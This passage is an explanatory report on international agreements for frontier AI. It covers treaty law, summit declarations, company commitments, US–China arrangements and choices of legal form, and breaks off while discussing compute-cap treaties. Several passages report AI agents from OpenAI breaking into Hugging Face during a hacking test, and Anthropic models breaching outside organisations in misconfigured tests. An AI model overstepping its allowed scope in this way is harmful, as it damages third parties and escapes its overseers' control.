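# Designing international agreements on frontier AI: legal form, duration and effects on non-parties

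## What an international agreement on frontier AI is and whom it binds

An international agreement on frontier AI is a set of rules or promises that states make to one another about the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems developers build on them. The models that count as "frontier" change as better ones arrive. The agreement can be a treaty, which is a written agreement between states, binding under international law. It can also be a political commitment, which is a declaration or pledge that its makers do not intend to be legally binding. Most of what states had agreed about AI by early December 2026 consisted of political commitments.

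### Frontier models and the countries that host them

Developers train a frontier model by passing enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights. This takes thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each chip performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach 10²² FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days.

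Those two totals are the thresholds in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both models were near the frontier in 2025 but not at it, so the prohibition would cover models well below the leading ones.

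Drafters favour compute because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which gives outsiders some hope of checking it. But compute is much weaker as a measure of danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces a particularly dangerous model, and that better algorithms and data each year make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable. A threshold that looks cautious at signing may therefore look lax a few years later. Developers also publish too little for outsiders to estimate the training compute of many models with confidence.

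Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China, home of DeepSeek. Other countries also have developers, such as Mistral AI in France. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough figures from advocates of a halt, and they predate the models of 2026. Still, an agreement without the two countries would miss most of the activity it was meant to govern. If only those two joined, developers elsewhere would not be bound, and that gap would grow over time.

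### Why governments are discussing agreements now

These models can cause harm outside the country where their developer is based. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, as the evaluation group METR reported in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

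By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two then agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments are also competing for the lead in AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of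 the technology, which his administration prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI. His declaration is a reason for caution about proposals that assume Washington would ratify an agreement.

### The life of a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the general rules about treaties. Many of these rules are defaults, which apply unless a treaty's drafters have written something else.

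Negotiation ends when the negotiating states adopt a text, which settles the wording but does not bind any state to follow it. All the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty so provides or the negotiators so agreed. If the treaty instead requires ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. If a state signed a treaty capping training compute and then rushed through a run far above the cap before the treaty took effect, other signatories could argue that it had breached Article 18, but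 the article does not specify how large a run would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, normally by depositing a document with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The state's constitution may require domestic approval first, which is a separate step. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession. When ratifying or acceding, a state may attach a reservation that excludes or changes how a provision applies to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose.

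The Vienna Convention's own record illustrates both routes. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* lists China as a party by accession since 1997. It also shows that the United States signed on 24 April 1970 but has not ratified, although President Nixon urged the Senate to consent, as the US Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) records.

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force. Drafters usually set a date or a number of ratifications for this. If they don't, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every negotiating state, so any one of them can block it. The Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, and a delay that long would span several generations of AI models. Article 25 partly addresses this problem by letting states agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally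 while they wait.

The parties must then carry out the treaty, which would be the most demanding stage for frontier AI. A party can easily comply with a ban on a single act it never wanted to commit. But testing models and reporting incidents are standing duties, which a party must perform repeatedly or continuously. They require staff, money and cooperation from companies for as long as the treaty lasts.

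Parties can amend a treaty by agreement, but under the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only those that accept it. If ten parties lowered a compute threshold and two refused, the old threshold would still govern relations between the ten and the two. Two versions of the treaty would then be in force, which is awkward for any rule whose value depends on everyone using the same number.

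Withdrawal ends a treaty for one party, while termination ends it for all. A party may withdraw as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and a state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty can end under its own terms, by consent of all the parties or through a later treaty that replaces it, and a material breach can give the other parties grounds to terminate it. A treaty does not end because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless the drafters provided otherwise. Termination releases the parties from future performance but does not affect the rights and obligations that performance has already created.

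### Treaties and political commitments

A political commitment skips most of these stages. Governments negotiate and announce it without having to ratify it, and they can drop it without a notice period. The other participants can complain, but dropping the commitment does not breach international law.

A document's title does not settle whether it is a treaty or a non-binding text. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A treaty may be called a convention, accord, protocol or memorandum, and a text called an "agreement" may bind nobody. In *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)*, the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between the two governments was a treaty.

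Whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on whether the states intended to be legally bound. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is working out how to establish that intention. Rolf Einar Fife, who chaired its drafting committee, presented five draft conclusions in June 2026. Under these, the reader of a document first looks for an express statement that it is, or is not, legally binding. If there is none, the reader weighs other elements as a whole, including the circumstances in which the participants adopted the text and their conduct afterwards. Fife (2026) explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that a clause declaring the text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show the intention. The committee did not make such a clause decisive, because other provisions, such as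 a procedure for settling disputes, might contradict it. One view in the committee was that the clause should at least create a presumption that the text is non-binding, but some members objected that this would let states freely disclaim obligations that the rest of the text plainly created. The conclusions are provisional, and the commission has yet to work out its list of indicators, but it is already clear enough that drafters should state the intention in the text and make the other clauses consistent with it.

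In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains for AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) calls the document a declaration, an accord and an agreement, but a reader cannot determine from any of these words whether it is binding.

Later that week Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen on human control of military AI, but no written statement from the talks included it. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, though Article 3 leaves open that others may have legal force. *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, from the American Society of International Law, quotes a legal restatement according to which oral agreements are as binding as written ones under customary international law (the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and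 accept them as law). The terms of an oral agreement are harder to prove, however. In an interview carried by The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and then of human involvement in every "major military operation". The second duty is much narrower, and no text shows which one the two presidents accepted.

### Parties, non-parties and companies

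Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, it creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a non-party) without that state's consent. A state that has signed but not ratified is still a non-party, though it has a limited duty under Article 18. The rule in Article 34 has exceptions, the most important of which is custom, but it is why a group of willing states cannot simply legislate for a reluctant one.

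The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention. The State Department considers "many" of its provisions to be customary law, according to a statement reproduced in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a manual for judges. In a treaty between the United States and China, the Convention's default rules would therefore bind the United States only where they reflect custom, so drafters would do well to write rules on amendment, breach and withdrawal into the text instead of relying on the defaults.

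Treaties are normally agreements between states, so OpenAI and DeepSeek would not be parties to a treaty on frontier AI even if every clause concerned what they do. The treaty would oblige the United States and China to control these companies, which each government would have to do through its own domestic law. If a legislature failed to pass the necessary statute, the state would be in breach, but the company would have broken no rule that applied to it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state could not use its domestic law as an excuse.

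Political commitments are open to more parties, because companies can sign them too. On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, joined governments in backing a common text at a remote meeting called by President Emmanuel Macron. The developers agreed to give information about known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué specified neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions.

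### The drafter's choices

A drafter starts from what states have already agreed, and in what form, and then chooses the legal form of the new text: a political commitment, a treaty with detailed obligations, or a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves the detail to later treaties called protocols. The drafter next settles the forum, the members and the conditions for entry into force. The text must then set out duties to evaluate and report, a way to keep those duties up to date, how long the agreement lasts, and on what terms a state may withdraw. The drafter also has to work out what the law allows members to do against states that do not join, and how far members can use trade, chips and market access to influence those states. Finally, the obligations must bind companies in practice, including those based in countries that never joined.

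## What states have already agreed, and in what form

By early December 2026, states had concluded one general treaty on AI, which was not yet in force. The other arrangements on frontier AI were summit declarations, voluntary commitments by companies, cooperation among testing institutes, two bodies set up by the UN General Assembly, and statements by the American and Chinese governments. Only some of these instruments deal with the most capable models in any depth.

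### The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, often cited by its treaty-series number, CETS 225. According to the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, its members started work on the treaty in 2019 and drafted it with observer states such as Canada, Japan and Mexico. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

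The convention covers activities in an AI system's lifecycle that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It has no compute threshold and no separate rules for frontier models. A welfare agency's scoring software therefore falls under the same articles as a chatbot built on the most capable model available.

A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Most of what frontier developers do is outside that category. For that work, Article 3 requires the party to address the risks that private actors create, either by applying the convention's main principles and duties to them or by taking other appropriate measures. The party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration later.

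The declarations made so far about private actors differ considerably. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces three of them in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify any.

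The convention also has wide exclusions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

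The research exclusion may matter as much for frontier AI as the security exclusion, because developers test powerful models and use them internally before releasing them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a party could argue that the convention still covers such testing. But it would have to explain how a break-in at a company interfered with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the parties have not yet interpreted the clause.

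Where the convention applies, each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes. The qualifier "where appropriate" gives governments much discretion over testing. Each party must also consider whether to impose a ban or moratorium on certain uses.

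Each party to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public and private actors. The conference decides the format. The reporting article does not require parties to report individual incidents or test results for individual models, and the convention has no penalties for a poor report. The convention has no end date. A party can leave at any time by notifying the Council's Secretary General, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period.

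Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* reports that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It had one, from the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026, almost a year after the European Commission submitted the text to the Council of the EU (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three from member states.

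Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch database still showed 21 signatures and one ratification on 23 October. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

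At the signing ceremony for the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the Council's Secretary General called it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach". But a state that did not help draft the convention can accede only after it enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to that state's invitation.

### The summit declarations

Governments have dealt with frontier models more directly at a series of AI summits, the first of which was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and said that developers had a strong responsibility for safety, including testing. The participants agreed to keep talking and to build a shared scientific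 understanding of the risks, but accepted no duty of their own to test models.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted a leaders' declaration. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, signed a longer ministerial statement in which they planned to work on common thresholds for severe risk before the next summit.

That summit met in Paris in February 2025, and its French hosts widened the agenda. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025) listed access to AI, jobs, the environment and energy use among the participants' priorities. It included safety in a list of qualities that AI should have. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Parmy Olson criticised governments for not turning the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements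 or setting clear thresholds for further audits.

China and India were among the 61 signatories of the Paris summit's declaration on AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Their stated objections differed, with Vice President J. D. Vance warning against excessive regulation and a British spokesperson saying the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance.

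The United States and the United Kingdom were again among the signatories at the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including China, endorsed its declaration, which supported secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary initiatives. The United States and China have now both joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but neither text obliges a government to do anything specific about a frontier model. Their support therefore doesn't show whether they would both sign a more demanding text.

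### The Seoul commitments and whether companies kept them

Companies made more precise promises than governments did. Sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. They would also be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information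 to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

A company can fail to meet its commitment by publishing no framework, publishing one that lacks the promised content, or ignoring the one it published. Public evidence is best on the first two. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the summit. There were 20 signatories by then, so at least eight were missing from the sample.

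The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall was not due to a lack of known methods. Companies generally failed to set quantitative limits on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

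These percentages don't measure compliance, because the criteria go beyond what the companies signed in Seoul. The researchers' work with SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, is another reason for caution. The missing pause thresholds are better evidence of compliance problems, since a company cannot easily keep a promise to stop at a threshold it has not set.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments has been publicly disputed at least once. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments do not provide for a body to decide such disputes.

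### Voluntary reporting and joint testing

The G7 standardised what companies disclose. In October 2023, under its Hiroshima AI Process, it issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, test their systems, handle incidents and secure their models. The OECD publishes the answers, which developers can update each year.

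Twenty organisations reported in the first round of the OECD framework. Its common questions make companies easier to compare than separate policy documents would, and firms outside the G7 can take part. But each company describes its own practice, and the OECD does not inspect the models or verify the answers. A developer can decline to report, or stop after a year, without breaking any rule of the framework.

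Testing institutes can examine the models directly. Several governments set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley, and in November 2024 institutes from nine countries and the EU launched a network in San Francisco, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the American, British, Japanese, Kenyan and Singaporean institutes. China is not a member.

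The institutes have tested the same models in joint exercises and compared their methods. This is useful groundwork for any future duty to evaluate, because two laboratories can get different results from one model if they use different prompts or tools. Membership does not give an institute the power to demand access to a model, so each institute relies on the developer's cooperation or its own country's law.

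### The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN bodies have the widest membership. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and in August 2025 the General Assembly passed the resolution creating both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Governments and other participants can discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal with non-military AI.

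The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, but a majority vote was enough to appoint them. In September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The panel can publish such warnings, but it cannot require developers to open their systems or governments to act on its findings.

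Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the Compact, said in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg that governments had resisted language on AI safety. Some developing countries suspected that rich ones would use safety as a reason to keep the technology from them, which is how they saw the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She now sees more agreement on managing risks. That suspicion could return if a treaty on frontier AI restricted training or chips without offering access to the technology in exchange.

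Dwan also pointed to UNESCO's 2021 ethical principles as the set with the widest support among states. They are recommendations about the ethics of AI in general. Separate talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have made their most specific arrangement with each other. Each government published its own account at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

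In the White House version, the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". In the version from China's State Council, they had agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents, called "SI incidents" in the White House text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

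Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that, according to the White House fact sheet, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government did not use it in the passage announcing the dialogue. If two governments can publish different names for their dialogue, drafters can expect disagreement over the definition of a frontier model.

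A more practical gap is the lack of clear rules for using the channel. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan noted, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of notification each side would give. Before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital network and the company noticed first. Under the passages quoted from the two governments' texts, Beijing would have a way to tell Washington, but no duty or deadline to do so.

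Neither statement sets a duration for the arrangement, provides for exit, or extends it to other states. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so Washington probably does not see the channel as the first part of a wider treaty.

Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where they reached their unwritten understanding on human control of military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An unwritten understanding cannot supply those limits. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their public accounts,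 so outsiders knew which decision it covered.

### The Finland–Norway call and the Paris Call

Other governments tried to go further. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's opening week, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a short declaration. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and signatories. The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with sufficient access. They call on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

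At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries signed, according to the Finnish-language announcement *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the President of the European Commission. Some reports, including Aguirre's, gave the figure as 22 countries. The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

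Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, overstated the declaration by describing it as a call for binding government oversight. The leaders say companies should include "mandatory" testing in their own protocols, and they ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. They do not define the capability thresholds. Singapore's foreign minister separately raised the idea of a treaty, a UN framework convention, a few days later.

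France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the common text from Macron's remote meeting. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, according to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office reproduced in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). All of them except France had already joined the September call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) also lists leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary as participants in the meeting, but none of their countries is on the list of signatories.

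The Canadian list has ten companies, compared with the seven whose executives attended. The ten are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta did not sign. Both had signed in Seoul.

The pledges are closer to standing duties than anything in the summit declarations. According to ABC Color, the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, to biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, and to loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository and strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems.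 Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

Much of this does not exist yet. The signatories will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for cooperation on incidents. Neither of the two largest AI powers signed, though the call remains open to others.

### Who has to test or report

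The table covers the instruments as they stood in early December 2026, using the October status of the Council of Europe convention.

| Instrument and date | Participants | Legal form | Continuing duties | Term or exit | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not in force | Once in force: manage risks; report on implementation | No end date; three months' notice | No obligations; accession by invitation |
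| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Political commitment | Continued talks and research | No exit clause | None |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023, and reporting framework, February 2025 | G7; 20 organisations in the first reporting round | Voluntary | Companies report on their own practices | Companies may stop | Open to firms outside the G7 |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Voluntary | Assess risks; publish a framework; disclose practice | No exit clause | None |
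| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Political commitment | Work on risk thresholds | No exit clause | None |
| Network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Technical cooperation | Joint tests; shared methods | Members may stop | Others may use published methods |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 signatories | Political commitment | No duty to test | No exit clause | None |
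| UN panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members may take part in the Dialogue; 40 experts on the panel | General Assembly resolution | Annual scientific report; meetings | Three-year terms for experts | No obligations for companies |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Political commitment | Voluntary initiatives | No exit clause | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Separate government statements | Talks; no stated duty to notify | No term stated | None |
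| Finland–Norway call, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Political commitment | Requests for testing and incident reports | No exit clause | Open to other leaders |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups | Political commitment | Evaluation, disclosure and early warning | No timetable announced | Open to new signatories |
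| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Unwritten; legal status unclear | Human involvement in military decisions | Unknown | None |

None of these instruments yet binds a state or a company under international law to test a frontier model or report an incident. The UN panel has a mandate to report every year, but its 40 experts must rely on what others disclose. Developers may have duties under domestic law, including the EU AI Act, but the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

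The Council of Europe convention would change this only in part. Once it is in force, its parties would have to adopt measures that include testing where appropriate, and report on how they implement it. The convention cannot enter into force before February 2027, and parties then have two years to submit a first report, so the EU would not have to submit one before February 2029.

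## Choosing the legal form

Drafters who want states to accept standing duties on frontier AI must choose what kind of document will contain them. Almost two-thirds of the leaders at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 raised AI in their speeches, but they had different forms in mind. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists a British proposal for global principles, a Turkish one for a UN convention and a Singaporean one for a framework convention. In December the political scientist Robert Trager argued for an international body that would set standards and leave governments to enact them.

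Drafters have four main options: a political commitment, a framework convention with later protocols, a treaty that sets limits in its own text, and a standards body that works through domestic law. They differ in how fast governments can conclude them, how precise they are, whose approval they need at home, what follows a breach, and how easily members can change the rules.

### Political commitments

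Political commitments are the fastest form because states can join by adding their names. The Finland–Norway call grew from 20 countries at its launch to more than 30, according to Regroup Playbook.

The AI summit declarations are vague, but a non-binding text can be as exact as a treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the US government treated as a political commitment, capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile at 300 kilograms, and gave international inspectors access to check both. A political commitment on frontier AI could similarly specify a compute threshold and an inspection routine. Its weakness is that a state can leave without breaching a treaty. President Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits.

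Some supporters of binding rules would start with political commitments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty prohibiting large training runs, sets out a possible sequence in its *Summary*. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs. They would conclude a binding agreement only after testing verification methods together. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) recommends a similar route, from voluntary pledges between laboratories to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

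MIRI suggests that an alarming near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers might move governments from early political commitments to a treaty. In the four months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments produced the Finland–Norway call, the US–China incident channel and the Paris Call, none of which was a treaty. A worse incident might have a different effect, but an early political commitment doesn't guarantee a later treaty.

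### A framework convention with later protocols

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", but he did not propose a text. Garekar reported that Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples.

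A framework convention could quickly set up an institution and state the aims because it would postpone the hardest questions, leaving the testing rules and limits to later protocols. The wait for those protocols can vary widely, as it did under the ozone and climate treaties.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research, information exchange and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the convention entered into force. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. It required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels and to halve it from July 1998. In 1990 the parties replaced the halving with a complete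 phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could move fast partly because the treaty has a procedure for adjustments. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an ordinary amendment.

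The climate regime began in the same form. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change opened for signature in June 1992 and entered into force in March 1994. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, but it did not enter into force until February 2005. Its first limits applied from 2008, sixteen years after the convention opened for signature. An amendment setting a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020 entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

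The Paris Agreement of December 2015 entered into force in less than eleven months, largely because its obligations are limited. Each party must prepare and regularly update its own emissions target but has no legal duty to meet it.

The ozone and climate regimes used the same legal form, so the form cannot explain the difference between them. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were expected, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits in 1986. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered whole economies. Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in its small number of developers and chip manufacturers. But neither the United States nor China can see a substitute for the technology, and each fears that the other will gain from its restraint. The climate record is therefore probably the better guide to how long a protocol on training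 limits would take. A protocol on incident reporting would burden the parties less, so it might come sooner.

Governments can also take credit for signing a framework convention and then put off the obligations. Even the first stage can be slow, and the Council of Europe's AI convention still does not have enough ratifications after more than two years. Drafters could make postponement less likely by negotiating the first protocol alongside the convention and opening both for signature together, although a dispute over the protocol might then hold up the convention.

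### A treaty with limits in its own text

Advocates of a halt want the limits in the treaty from the start. Miotti (2023) published an early draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written when he worked at the AI company Conjecture. The draft would have prohibited AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and required states to regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have reported their own large concentrations of chips.

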